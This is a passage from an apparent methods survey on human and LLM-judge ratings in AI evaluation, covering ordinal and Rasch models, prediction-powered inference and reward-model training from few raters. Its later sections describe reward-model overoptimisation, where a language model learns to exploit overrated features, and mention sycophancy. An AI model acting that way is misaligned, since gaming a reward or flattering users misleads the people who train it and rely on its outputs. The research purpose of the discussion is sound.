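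Howcroft and Rieser asked whether it matters that the regression is ordinal. An earlier analysis, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), had used linear mixed-effects models, which treat scores as evenly spaced. It found that even when raters varied little, a study with 100 items would need ten or more ratings per item to detect a difference of 5% of the scale, or 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Howcroft and Rieser objected that its simulated scores were evenly spaced too, unlike real ones. They fitted ordered-probit models to several sets of human ratings and simulated 100 studies for each combination of these conditions:

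- 50, 100 or 500 items per system
- 3 or 10 ratings per item
- a difference between two systems of a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the distance between neighbouring thresholds

The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the linear one in every condition. With 50 items it did about as well as the linear model did with 100. The advantage was greatest when raters varied a lot and the difference was small, which is common. In the real data, nine of 12 systems differed from their comparison by less than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. With 100 items and three ratings each, a researcher would need the ordinal model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, unless the raters varied unusually little.

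These results probably overstate the benefit. The simulated scores came from an ordered-probit model, so the ordinal analysis's assumptions were exactly right, which they never will be with real raters. None of the simulated differences was zero, so the study could not test whether the ordinal model produces more false positives. For a developer who already plans to use mixed-effects regression, the ordinal version is still the better default, because it takes little extra work and makes a more realistic assumption about the scale. Neither version makes up for a shortage of raters; in Steen and Markert's simulations, the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply when only a few took part.

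### People and language models on one scale

A Rasch model can also compare human raters with language models that score the same items. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments (the items). The annotators answered ten questions (the criteria) about each comment, ranging from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. The corpus deliberately links raters through 70 reference comments, each rated by more than 200 people.

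Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the model to the human ratings alone. They then had nine language models answer the same questions and fitted the model to those answers, with the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed at the values from the human fit. This puts the language models' severities on the same scale as the human raters'. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of summary ratings, fits people and language models separately, so a severity of 0.5 in one fit may not equal 0.5 in the other.

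Higher scores in the corpus mean more hateful, so a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine language models were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 was the closest to the median person, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest, at −1.27. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 3.6 times those of a rater with severity zero. Across 33 language models, more capable models tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), but many of the 33 come from the same few companies and are not independent cases.

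However, a single severity estimate describes these nine language models poorly. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of language model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the general question about hate speech than their overall severity implied, and most were less likely to do so on the questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide. For one comment about disabled people, 75% of human annotators saw a call for genocide, but only one of the nine models did. Adjusting a model's answers by its overall severity would therefore correct too little on the general question and too much on the questions about extreme speech. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. All nine models were more likely to see hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their overall severity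 implied.

Four of the language models also became significantly more severe when Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions. The odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful answer fell by almost half. A correction calculated with one prompt may therefore not be valid for another.

The thresholds showed a problem that the agreement coefficients did not. On the questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide, the language models' thresholds were out of order, so the five answer options did not work as five increasing degrees. Yet the language models agreed well with each other on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. Human raters also had trouble with some of these scales, and the researchers had to merge the five options into two for several questions, including genocide, to get a usable human scale.

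The study compares raters but does not test whether adjusting a few raters' scores for severity brings them closer to the large-sample value. The reference comments would allow that test. An analyst could take three of a comment's 200 ratings, adjust each for its rater's severity as estimated from that rater's other ratings, and check whether the adjusted average is closer than the unadjusted one to the average of the remaining 197.

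### Flagging and retraining raters

Rasch estimates can be useful even to a developer who doesn't trust the adjusted scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest using the estimates to find raters who need help, since a severe rater and one who overuses the middle of the scale need different instructions, and an agreement coefficient doesn't distinguish between them. The severe rater could review examples of work that deserves a 5, while the other rater needs examples from both ends of the scale.

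One proposed rule is to flag raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on each measure. It suits testing companies with hundreds of raters. In a group of 15, the usual way of calculating percentiles would always flag the most lenient and the most severe person, even if they differed by a trivial amount. A small project would do better to set a limit in points, for example by reviewing anyone whose severity shifts a typical item's score by more than half a point.

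To find central raters, Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, from the manual for the Facets program that Sachdeva and Boudol used, suggests giving each rater a separate rating scale and looking for very high probabilities in the middle categories. Jin and Eckes compared four statistics in simulations. The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds did well, and so did the correlation between the scores the model expects from her and her deviations from them. This correlation is negative for a central rater, because she scores good items too low and poor ones too high. The standard deviation of her raw scores also did well, and a developer without Rasch software can use it if the raters saw similar items. *Infit*, a popular measure of how far a rater's scores depart from the model's predictions, is the one to avoid, because it gave inconsistent results and could point in the wrong direction when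 some criteria were much harder than others.

Retraining a rater defeats the purpose if the developer recruited her to represent a community. Even where a correct standard exists, it makes sense to review the items that other raters also scored and ask an unusual rater for her reasons before retraining her, because she may have noticed an error the others missed.

Retraining also violates the standard model's assumption of constant severity. An analyst should treat the person before and after training as two raters, although this leaves fewer scores for each. Severity can also drift without retraining. Mignemi and colleagues allow for this by letting a rater's severity depend on the quality of the item she scored just before, and by letting raters' ability to tell good items from bad change as they warm up or tire. To fit such a model, the developer needs a record of the order in which each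 rater saw the items. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* proposes a model for raters who are stricter at some thresholds on the scale than at others. In simulated and real examinations, this affected who passed. A developer who counts only scores of 4 or higher as acceptable has a similar pass mark, so a rater who is strict only between 3 and 4 could change the results considerably even if her average severity looks normal.

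## Predicting a larger group's ratings from a few raters

A developer can use past data to learn how a few people's scores relate to those of a larger group, rather than assume a formula for how raters turn quality into scores, as a Rasch model does. This can predict the full distribution of the group's scores, which matters when an average would hide a split in opinion. Language models can also cheaply score outputs that nobody has rated, but people still have to check those scores.

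### Mixing the observed scores with a prior

Suppose three raters give an answer a 5, a 4 and a 3. Taken literally, a third of the population would give each of those scores, and nobody would give a 1 or a 2. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, call the simple remedy *regularised averaging*. It mixes the observed distribution with a prior one, such as the typical distribution of scores across all answers:

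$$Q(y) = \gamma\, Q_0(y) + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[y_r \le y]$$

$Q(y)$ is the predicted share of the population that would give a score of $y$ or lower, and $Q_0(y)$ is the same share under the prior. The term $\mathbf{1}[y_r \le y]$ is 1 if rater $r$ gave $y$ or lower and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weight $\gamma$ by testing which value predicts best.

If the prior puts 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% on the scores from 1 to 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.4, the prediction for this answer is 4%, 4%, 28%, 32% and 32%. Its average is 3.84, between the raters' 4.0 and the prior's 3.6. The developer would get the same number by shrinking the raters' average directly.

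### Learning from a reference group

Kagrecha and colleagues compare this with a small neural network, which works in three steps:

1. The usual raters and a larger reference group score the same training items.
2. The network learns to predict the reference group's distribution from the usual raters' scores. Each rater always has the same input position, so the network can learn that one person is severe or that another's scores say little about anyone else's.
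3. For new items, only the usual raters give scores, and the network predicts how the reference group would have scored them.

Both methods need a measure of error that respects the order of the categories. Suppose everyone gives the top score on a three-point scale. One prediction puts 99% on the middle score and 0.5% on each of the others, and another puts 99% on the lowest score. The usual log loss is 5.30 for both, because it looks only at the 0.5% that each put on the correct score. Kagrecha and colleagues apply the log loss to cumulative shares instead:

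$$L = -\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y=1}^{m-1}\Big[P(y)\log Q(y) + (1-P(y))\log\big(1-Q(y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the number of categories and $P(y)$ is the share of the reference group that gave a score of $y$ or lower. The prediction that favoured the middle score now has a loss of 2.65, and the one that favoured the lowest score has a loss of 4.95.

The network should predict better than regularised averaging because it uses information that averaging discards. To predict the share of people who would give a 3 or lower, averaging uses only whether each rater gave a 3 or lower. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 therefore lead to the same predicted share as scores of 5, 5 and 1. But the 1 may be a sign that other people would also dislike the answer, unless it came from someone who gives 1s all the time. The network can account for both possibilities. A yes/no scale has only one cut-off, so averaging discards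 none of this information. Kagrecha and colleagues argue that averaging discards more as the number of categories grows, which increases the network's advantage.

The argument holds only if the extra detail in longer scales is informative and the network has enough training data to use it. It applies to predicted shares rather than averages. A developer who needs only the average already uses the full value of each score, since a 1 lowers the average more than a 3 does.

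### Thirty-nine people and 1,020 questions

None of the existing feedback datasets that Kagrecha and colleagues considered was suitable for testing this. Some had too few raters per item or too few answer options, and one let people see earlier ratings before giving their own. The researchers therefore used a language model to write new questions on social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations. Crowdworkers in Thailand answered them in Thai on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. Thirty-nine people answered all 1,020 questions.

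The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to the input group and 19 to the reference group. They compared the two methods using 2 to 18 people from the input group, averaging the results over 30 random orders in which people were added. The network made predictions only for questions it had not seen in training.

On the 5-point scale, the network matched the accuracy of regularised averaging with 44% fewer raters, or about ten instead of 18. On the 11-point scale it needed 54% fewer, or about eight. On the binary scale it still needed about 17, so knowing who gave each answer helped little when the answers were only yes or no.

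People answered only on the 11-point scale, and the researchers derived the binary and 5-point answers from those, partly at random. For the binary scale, they assigned each neutral answer to a random side. For the 5-point scale, they turned a −3 into a −2 with 20% probability and into a −1 otherwise. People given five options might use them differently. The crowdworkers also weren't very consistent. When a question came up twice, their two answers differed by 1.54 points on average, and one person's differed by more than four.

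The reference group is also small. If half the population would give a certain score or lower, the share among 19 people is typically off by 11 percentage points. This noise alone would not favour either method, but the network was trained on the same 19 people whose answers it later predicted. It could therefore pick up their particular habits, while regularised averaging used only their overall distribution of scores. Training the network on some of the reference group and testing it on the others would show how much of its advantage holds for new people.

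Regularised averaging is a weak baseline in one respect, because it doesn't adjust for raters' severity or centrality. The study didn't test centring or a Rasch model, either of which might achieve part of the saving with much less training data. The questions were about people's own lives and opinions, so it is uncertain whether ratings of chatbot answers would show the same pattern.

### When the training ratings pay for themselves

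The reference group's ratings cost money too. Kagrecha and colleagues imagine a developer with 10,000 items who would otherwise collect 20 ratings for each, or 200,000 in total. They assume a more cautious saving of 29%, which they found for 5-point scores when they measured errors in a way that suits reward models. The developer would then need 14 regular raters per item, or 140,000 ratings. Training the network takes another 20 people for each of 1,000 items, which adds 20,000 ratings and reduces the overall saving to 20%.

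The training cost is fixed, so at six ratings saved per item, the developer breaks even at about 3,300 items. A developer who normally uses five raters gains much less. If the 29% reduction still held, they would need 3.55 raters, which rounds up to four. That saves one rating per item, so they would break even at 20,000 items. With three raters, a 29% reduction is less than one rater, so it saves nothing.

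The example also assumes that the same 14 people rate all 10,000 items. In most projects, different people rate different items, so the network's input would have many gaps. Kagrecha and colleagues suggest marking the missing scores in the network's input, and adding information about the items and raters when many scores are missing, but they tested neither idea.

### Correcting machine scores with a human sample

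Human ratings are scarcer still when the developer has thousands of outputs and can afford people for only a hundred of them. A language model can score them all, but its average may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates the model's error from the outputs that people have rated and corrects the average for it:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{rated}} (y_i - f_i)$$

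Suppose a machine gives 2,000 answers an average score of 3.9. People rate a random 100 of them and give an average of 3.4, while the machine's average for the same 100 is 3.8. The machine's average is 0.4 too high on this sample, so we subtract 0.4 from 3.9 to get a corrected average of 3.5 for all 2,000 answers. This is slightly higher than the human average of 3.4 because the machine's average was lower for the sample than for the full set, which suggests that the 100 answers were a little worse than the rest.

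A poor machine judge can make this estimate less precise than the human average alone. A refined version therefore gives the machine's contribution a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain human average. The best weight is the slope of a line that predicts human scores from machine scores. In the example, a weight of 0.6 would give 3.46.

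Researchers often skip the correction if the machine agrees well with people on a test sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that significance tests on raw machine scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a machine judge with little random noise agrees well with people, but the low noise also makes even a small bias towards one system look statistically significant.

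The correction can make an estimate less accurate if the human-rated outputs differ from the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, examine answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In a human-rated set where half the answers are right, it accepts 60%, so the correction subtracts 10 points. In a new set where 90% are right, it accepts 84%, and the same correction lowers this to 74%, further from the true 90%.

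Lee and colleagues avoid this by estimating the two acceptance rates separately. If $\hat p$ is the share that the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of right answers it accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers it rejects, the corrected share is

$$\frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

or (0.84 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, which is exactly 90%. This works as long as the two rates stay the same in the new set. But the division magnifies random errors, and none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot replies, was accurate enough for this method to beat using the same number of human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen weight is safer in this respect, because it can largely ignore a poor judge.

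### How many outputs people still need to rate

The gain depends on how well the machine scores predict the human ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning a study. It uses a *doubly robust estimator*, which reduces to prediction-powered inference when every output has the same chance of a human rating. If $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the human scores and the predictions made from the machine's, Kim's formula simplifies to

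$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{R^2}{N} + \frac{1-R^2}{n}$$

where $n^*$ is the number of human-rated outputs that would give the same precision without a machine. For a target of 200, people have to rate this many:

| $R^2$ | With 400 machine scores | With 2,000 machine scores | With unlimited machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

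The last column is $n^*(1-R^2)$, the minimum however many machine scores are used. Arawjo's simulations led to a similar rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using at a squared correlation of 0.4 or more and too poor below 0.2.

$R^2$ has to come from a pilot, which may overestimate it. If a developer plans for 0.7 and collects 65 human ratings and 2,000 machine scores, but the true value is 0.5, the result is as precise as an estimate from 126 human-rated outputs instead of the planned 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of $R^2$.

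People can also rate more of the outputs that the machine judges less accurately. The estimator then weights each human correction by the inverse of that output's chance of selection, so an output with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. In one of Kim's examples, $R^2$ is 0.8 for half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The design that needs the fewest human ratings has people rate 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second, for a total of 94. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195, but that design assigns most of the human ratings to outputs the machine judges well. By the same formula, giving every output an equal chance of selection needs only about 101. Even with $R^2$ values as far apart as 0.8 and 0.1, unequal sampling needed at most 12.9% fewer human ratings than equal sampling.

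The number of human labels needed depends on the analysis. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15, which is the minimum for the method to function, but the result may still be imprecise. With the variances used so far, 15 single ratings and an $R^2$ of 0.4 give a standard error of at least 0.20 points. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found that corrections became unstable below 200 expert labels when estimating five regression coefficients, which is harder than estimating one average.

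In tests on four text datasets, prediction-powered inference was on average more accurate than the expert labels alone at every sample size. A related method, *design-based supervised learning*, trains a model to predict expert labels from the machine's labels and other features, then corrects those predictions. It was usually more accurate than prediction-powered inference, but on one dataset it was less accurate than the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

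Because the results are so uneven, a simple design is a sensible default. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using machine scores to organise a simple human sample, and says that any further correction "should earn its place". For example, a developer could sort the outputs into bands by machine score and have people rate some from each band.

### Learning what people value from machine judges

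Prediction-powered inference corrects a system's average. It doesn't say which answers the machine misjudged, since subtracting 0.4 from every score leaves their order unchanged. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, from Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, try to predict human scores for single prompts. They arrange all the scores in a three-way table of systems, prompts and raters, which mathematicians call a *tensor*, and describe it with a small number of hidden skills. This is *tensor factorisation*. The quality of system $s$'s answer to prompt $p$ in the eyes of rater $r$ is

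$$\Psi_{spr} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \theta_{sd}\, a_{pd}\, g_{rd}$$

Here $\theta_{sd}$ is how good the system is at skill $d$, $a_{pd}$ is how much the prompt requires that skill, and $g_{rd}$ is how much the rater cares about it. Each rater also has thresholds that turn this quality into a score.

Suppose there are two skills, reasoning and style. System A scores 2 and 1 on them, system B scores 1 and 3, and a prompt demands them at levels of 1 and 0.5. People weight the skills at 1 and 0.2, so they rate A's answer 2.1 and B's 1.3. A machine judge with weights of 0.5 and 1 rates A's answer 1.5 and B's 2.0, reversing the order. Its scores still help to reveal the systems' skills and the prompts' demands. Once these are known, a few human scores can show how much people care about each skill.

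The method first estimates parameters for the systems, prompts and machine judges from machine scores alone. It then holds the system and prompt parameters fixed and estimates only the human weights and thresholds. Maia Polo and colleagues used ten skills, so the second step estimates just 14 numbers on a 5-point scale.

The method was tested on three benchmarks. One, BigGen Bench, has 2,780 human scores for four language models' answers to 695 prompts, along with scores from 15 machine judges. With 10% of the human scores, fewer than one for every two prompts, the method could distinguish some of the models within individual task categories. On Gecko, a benchmark for image generators, 10% meant fewer than two human comparisons per prompt. The method predicted held-out human judgements better than models that used no machine scores, and the benefit was clearest where human data were scarce.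 It also predicted the average score of a system that people had not rated at all, although two of the benchmarks had only four systems on which to test this.

The method's conclusions about single prompts need more caution. On human votes from LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), it found Llama 3.3 70B better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8% of prompts and found no clear difference on another 24%. Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that Llama could replace Gemini on these 32% of prompts with no loss. But failing to find a difference is not evidence that the two models are equal, and most of these prompts had no human comparison of the two. The confidence intervals also omit error from the first stage of fitting.

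Adding machine judges helps only if they detect different things. On Gecko and LMArena, all the judges were the same small Gemini model with different instructions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that correlated errors can reduce a large panel to a few effective votes. If each pair of 32 judges had errors correlated at 0.5, averaging their scores would reduce error only about as much as averaging two independent judges. If none of the judges detects that the chatbot left out the application deadline, no hidden skill will represent that omission.

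### Human samples that are noisy themselves

These methods treat the human scores as the truth and correct the machine's scores against them. Kim acknowledges this limitation, as do Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues. The human score is often a single rating, and any error the raters share carries over into the corrected result.

Suppose one person rates 100 answers, a machine scores 2,000, and the machine's scores correlate at 0.85 with the large-sample values. With the variances used throughout, the usual calculation gives the corrected average a standard error of 0.08. But the rater's severity shifts all 100 human scores, and the correction applies that shift to the whole set. The average's true standard error as an estimate of what raters in general would give is 0.33, and more machine scores would not reduce it. If 100 different people each rated one answer, the true standard error would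 be 0.09 for the same number of ratings. In a comparison of two systems, the severity would cancel if the same person rated both.

Random noise in human scores also limits how well any machine can appear to agree with people. With a single-rater reliability of 0.40, the judge in this example would have an $R^2$ of only 0.29 against single ratings, which makes it barely worth using by Arawjo's rule of thumb. This $R^2$ is a fair estimate of how much the judge reduces the need for human ratings, since the noise in those ratings remains in the correction, but it is a poor measure of how good the judge is.

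Maia Polo and colleagues' model uses one set of weights and thresholds for all people, as if they were a single rater. It therefore can't be used to determine whether a low human score came from a severe rater, and if only a few people supply the sample, their tastes become the human standard. The choice of people can matter a great deal. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) compared an automated judge named Jev with two groups who had rated the relevance of the same 1,500 summaries. Jev's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the average of three experts and 0.06 with the average of five crowdworkers.

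### Machine judges that keep to the middle

Machine judges, like people, can show centrality, a tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale. Agrawal and Mamidi also had Jev, a machine judge that returns scores without writing text, rate how funny 1,500 edited headlines were. Jev put 59% of its scores in the middle fifth of the scale, compared with 20% of the averages from five human raters. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.58 times that of the human averages. Two other machine judges put about 39% of their scores in the middle fifth.

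Rater error makes the human averages spread more widely than the large-sample values, which explains part of the difference between their spread and Jev's. If five-person averages had a reliability of 0.77, as in the earlier example, Jev's spread would be about 0.66 times that of the large-sample values. Jev would still rate far too few headlines as very funny or very unfunny.

Stretching Jev's scores to match the human spread would make them less accurate. Matching the spread means multiplying each score's distance from the mean by about 1.7. But Jev's scores have a correlation of only about 0.35 with the human averages, and at that level the best prediction multiplies the distance by about 0.6. Most of the differences between Jev's scores are unrelated to what people found funny, and stretching enlarges those too. A developer who wants to know what share of headlines people would find very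 funny has to estimate it from human ratings, with the machine's scores as a supplement.

The direction of the distortion also varies from task to task. When Jev rated the relevance of summaries, its scores spread slightly more widely than the human averages, and only 8% fell in the middle fifth, compared with 18% of the human averages. Rewording the humour scale to have seven levels instead of four lowered Jev's scores by nearly 8% of the scale's range but hardly changed the order of the headlines. A developer therefore needs a fresh human sample before applying a correction estimated for one task or version of the scale to another.

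## What happens when few-rater scores train a model

A reward model has to generalise to outputs that nobody has rated, and it learns to do this from thousands of human labels. One wrong label therefore matters less than it would when scoring a single answer, but an error that recurs across many labels matters more, because the language model then learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

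### From graded marks to rewards

Developers usually show a rater two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better and by how much. The scale might run from −3 (the second is much better) to +3 (the first is much better), with 0 for no preference. According to Kagrecha and colleagues, several projects, including ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, generally kept only the direction of each score when turning the scores into training data. Most dropped scores at or near 0, while OpenAI's WebGPT counted a 0 as half a vote for each response.

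Suppose five raters mark a pair +3, +1, +1, 0 and −1. If the developer drops the 0, the first response gets 3 of 4 votes, or 75%. If the 0 counts as half a vote for each response, the first response gets 70%. If the developer keeps only marks beyond ±1, only the +3 remains and the first response gets 100%.

Call the share $p$ and the rewards of the two responses $g_1$ and $g_2$. Training the reward model means minimising the *logistic loss*

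$$L = -p\,\log\sigma(g_1-g_2) - (1-p)\log\sigma(g_2-g_1), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For a single pair, the loss is smallest when $g_1-g_2=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 when the share $p$ is 75%. The developer doesn't have to calculate the share, because adding up the losses for the separate votes has the same effect. Training therefore effectively averages the raters' preferences.

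The difference between two responses' rewards reflects how consistently people prefer one, which can differ from how much better they think it is. If everyone prefers the response without a typo, the loss pushes the two rewards as far apart as if everyone had rejected a dangerous response. With one rater per pair, the share of raters who prefer a given response is always 0% or 100%, so the loss on that pair alone would be smallest at an infinite difference. The difference stays finite because raters choose differently on similar pairs and because developers limit how closely the model can fit its data.

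Keeping only the direction can also reverse a result. Marks of +1, +1 and −3 give the first response two votes out of three, although their average, −0.33, favors the second. The person who gave the −3 may have noticed a serious error. Keeping only the direction does prevent a rater who marks everything ±3 from having more influence than one who marks everything ±1. But if the developer drops weak marks, a rater who never goes beyond ±1 loses her vote entirely.

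Kagrecha and colleagues tested whether the discarded detail is useful, using error measures modelled on these losses. Their network, which uses the full ratings, matched regularised averaging with 29% fewer raters on a 5-point scale and 36% fewer on an 11-point scale. Both reductions were smaller than when predicting the whole distribution of scores.

They didn't train a reward model or a language model to confirm the benefit, but assumed that labels of equal quality would produce equally good models. Their data were also answers to questions about social attitudes rather than comparisons of responses. The actual saving could be smaller, because a reward model already combines evidence from many similar pairs and may gain little from a better label on each one.

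### Severity in scores and in comparisons

A developer can also train a reward model on scores for single responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) rescaled ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and minimised the squared difference between each rating and the model's prediction. Training this way also averages the ratings, since the best prediction for a group of similar responses is their mean rating.

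Ines's severity cancels out when she scores both responses in a pair, but not when Ruth scores one of them. With the variances used throughout, this makes little difference for a random pair. The higher-scoring response is actually better 73% of the time when one person scores both, and 72% when two people do.

A rater's severity does more harm when it coincides with a feature that the reward model can detect. Suppose one system writes in bullet points, and Ines, the harsher rater, scores all its answers while Ruth scores the other systems' answers. The reward model will learn to score bullet points lower, and more ratings from the same two people will reinforce this. If Ines instead scores every answer about tax and Ruth every answer about health, the reward model will give lower rewards to answers about tax. This should do little harm, because a language model controls its responses but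 not its prompts.

### Which errors a reward model learns

Suppose 70% of people prefer responses that include an example. A developer has 1,000 pairs that differ in this way, each labelled by one person. Any one label has a 30% chance of going against the majority, but the 1,000 labels together estimate the 70% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Having five raters label each of 200 pairs would produce the same number of labels and an estimate that is no more precise, or less precise if the preference varied from pair to pair. For training, as for comparing systems, one rater per item can therefore be the best use of a budget.

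Independent noise still has some effect. If raters mistakenly pick the response they like less 20% of the time, the 70% falls to 62% and the reward difference falls from 0.85 to 0.49. If mistakes are equally common everywhere, small reward differences all shrink by about 40%, and the developer can compensate by optimising harder. But mistakes are probably more common for factual accuracy, which takes effort to check, than for tone. The reward for accuracy would then shrink more, and the language model would learn to sacrifice accuracy for tone more readily than people want.

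Noise also matters for features that are rare in the training data. If only ten pairs differ in whether they include an example, there is a 15% chance that at least half the raters will choose the less popular response. The reward model may then learn no preference or the wrong one.

Errors that raters share do not average out. If people who can't check a claim favour the more confident wording, a reward model trained on their labels will favour it too, even with a million labels. Earlier research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views.

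When errors come from raters' personal tastes, the number of raters in the whole project matters more than the number per item. Suppose one rater always prefers bullet points and the others have no preference. If three raters share the labelling equally, they choose bullet points 67% of the time, and bullet points get an extra reward of 0.69. With 60 raters, those figures fall to 51% and 0.03. But a large workforce doesn't help if most of its members share the same taste.

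### When working conditions affect raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a shared error that could arise even in a large workforce. They suggest that raters who work under prolonged strain, for example with distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. Their argument has four steps:

1. **Labelling.** Normally, raters prefer the comforting response with probability $p_0$. Strain raises this by $\delta$ and affects a share $f$ of the labels, so the overall probability is $p_0+f\delta$. If $f$ is 0.20 and $\delta$ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53%.
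2. **Aggregation.** More labels measure the 53% more precisely but don't bring it back to 50%. Raters with the same employer may also be under strain at the same time, which makes their labels less independent. In groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.
3. **Reward modelling.** A preference of 53% gives the comforting response a reward advantage of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12.
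4. **Optimisation.** Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength $\lambda$, ideal training multiplies the odds of the comforting response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$. That is 1.13 when $\lambda$ is 1, and 3.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements of strain or its effects among people who compare chatbot responses, and most of the evidence they cite about working conditions comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They propose checking whether preferences drift during a session or as the share of distressing prompts rises. Developers could do this if they recorded who made each judgement and when.

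Optimisation magnifies real preferences in the same way, so a three-point shift matters most where people would otherwise have almost no preference. If 70% of unstrained raters preferred a brisk answer, the shift would reduce this to 67%, and the language model would still learn to give brisk answers.

### Why optimisation favours overestimates

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-N*, in which the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. That response tends to be good but overrated by the reward model, for the same reason that top-scoring answers get lower scores when new people rate them.

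Suppose that the quality of responses to a prompt has a variance of 0.4, and that the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have a variance of 0.2. A third of the winner's apparent advantage is then error. The last column also assumes that one response in 100 has a feature that the reward model overrates so much that the response always wins, although such responses are only average in quality.

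| Responses (N) | Apparent gain | Real gain | Real gain with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 1.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.94 | 1.29 | 0.47 |

Choosing from more responses always helps when none has the flaw, though by less than it appears to. When 1% of responses have the flaw, the winner of 100 is worse than the winner of 16, because the chance that at least one response has it rises from 15% to 63%. A developer who checked the reward model on a random sample of responses could easily miss such a rare problem. Training the language model can do more damage than selection, since it can make the flawed responses common.

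Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite simulations by Gao and colleagues that showed this kind of decline. A larger reward model stood in for the truth, and its score started to fall while the reward kept rising.

Errors that began as independent noise can also cause this problem, because a trained reward model repeats the errors it learned, while a new rater would make different ones. If a few careless labels lead the reward model to overrate a rare phrase, the language model can keep using that phrase to raise its score.

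### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) tried to predict how much people would benefit from optimisation before anyone carried it out. They used one rater's scores as the *proxy*, in place of a reward model, and the average of the other raters' scores for the same items as the reference. They repeated this with different raters as the proxy.

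Their data were 1,600 news summaries scored by five crowd workers and three experts, machine translations scored from the errors raters marked, and machine-written stories. A further test on the summaries used GPT-4o's scores as the proxy and human scores as the reference.

The study's main tests generate no new text. They give more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculate how much the weighted average of the reference scores rises. The strength of the weighting, $d$, is its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from equal weights. It is 0 when all items count equally, and at 0.10 the average proxy score rises by about 0.45 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. For small $d$,

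$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{d} + Bd, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{proxy},\text{reference})}{\text{SD}(\text{proxy})}$$

The second term, $B$, allows the curve to bend and is negative when the gain levels off. With the variances used throughout and normally distributed scores, $B$ is zero. The real gain at $d=0.10$ is then 0.18 with a one-rater proxy and 0.23 with a three-rater average, and it would be 0.28 with error-free scores.

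Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items and tested the forecast on the rest. The table shows average results at $d=0.10$, in each dataset's own units:

| Items and proxy | Actual gain | Forecast error | Forecast error without $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one person | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
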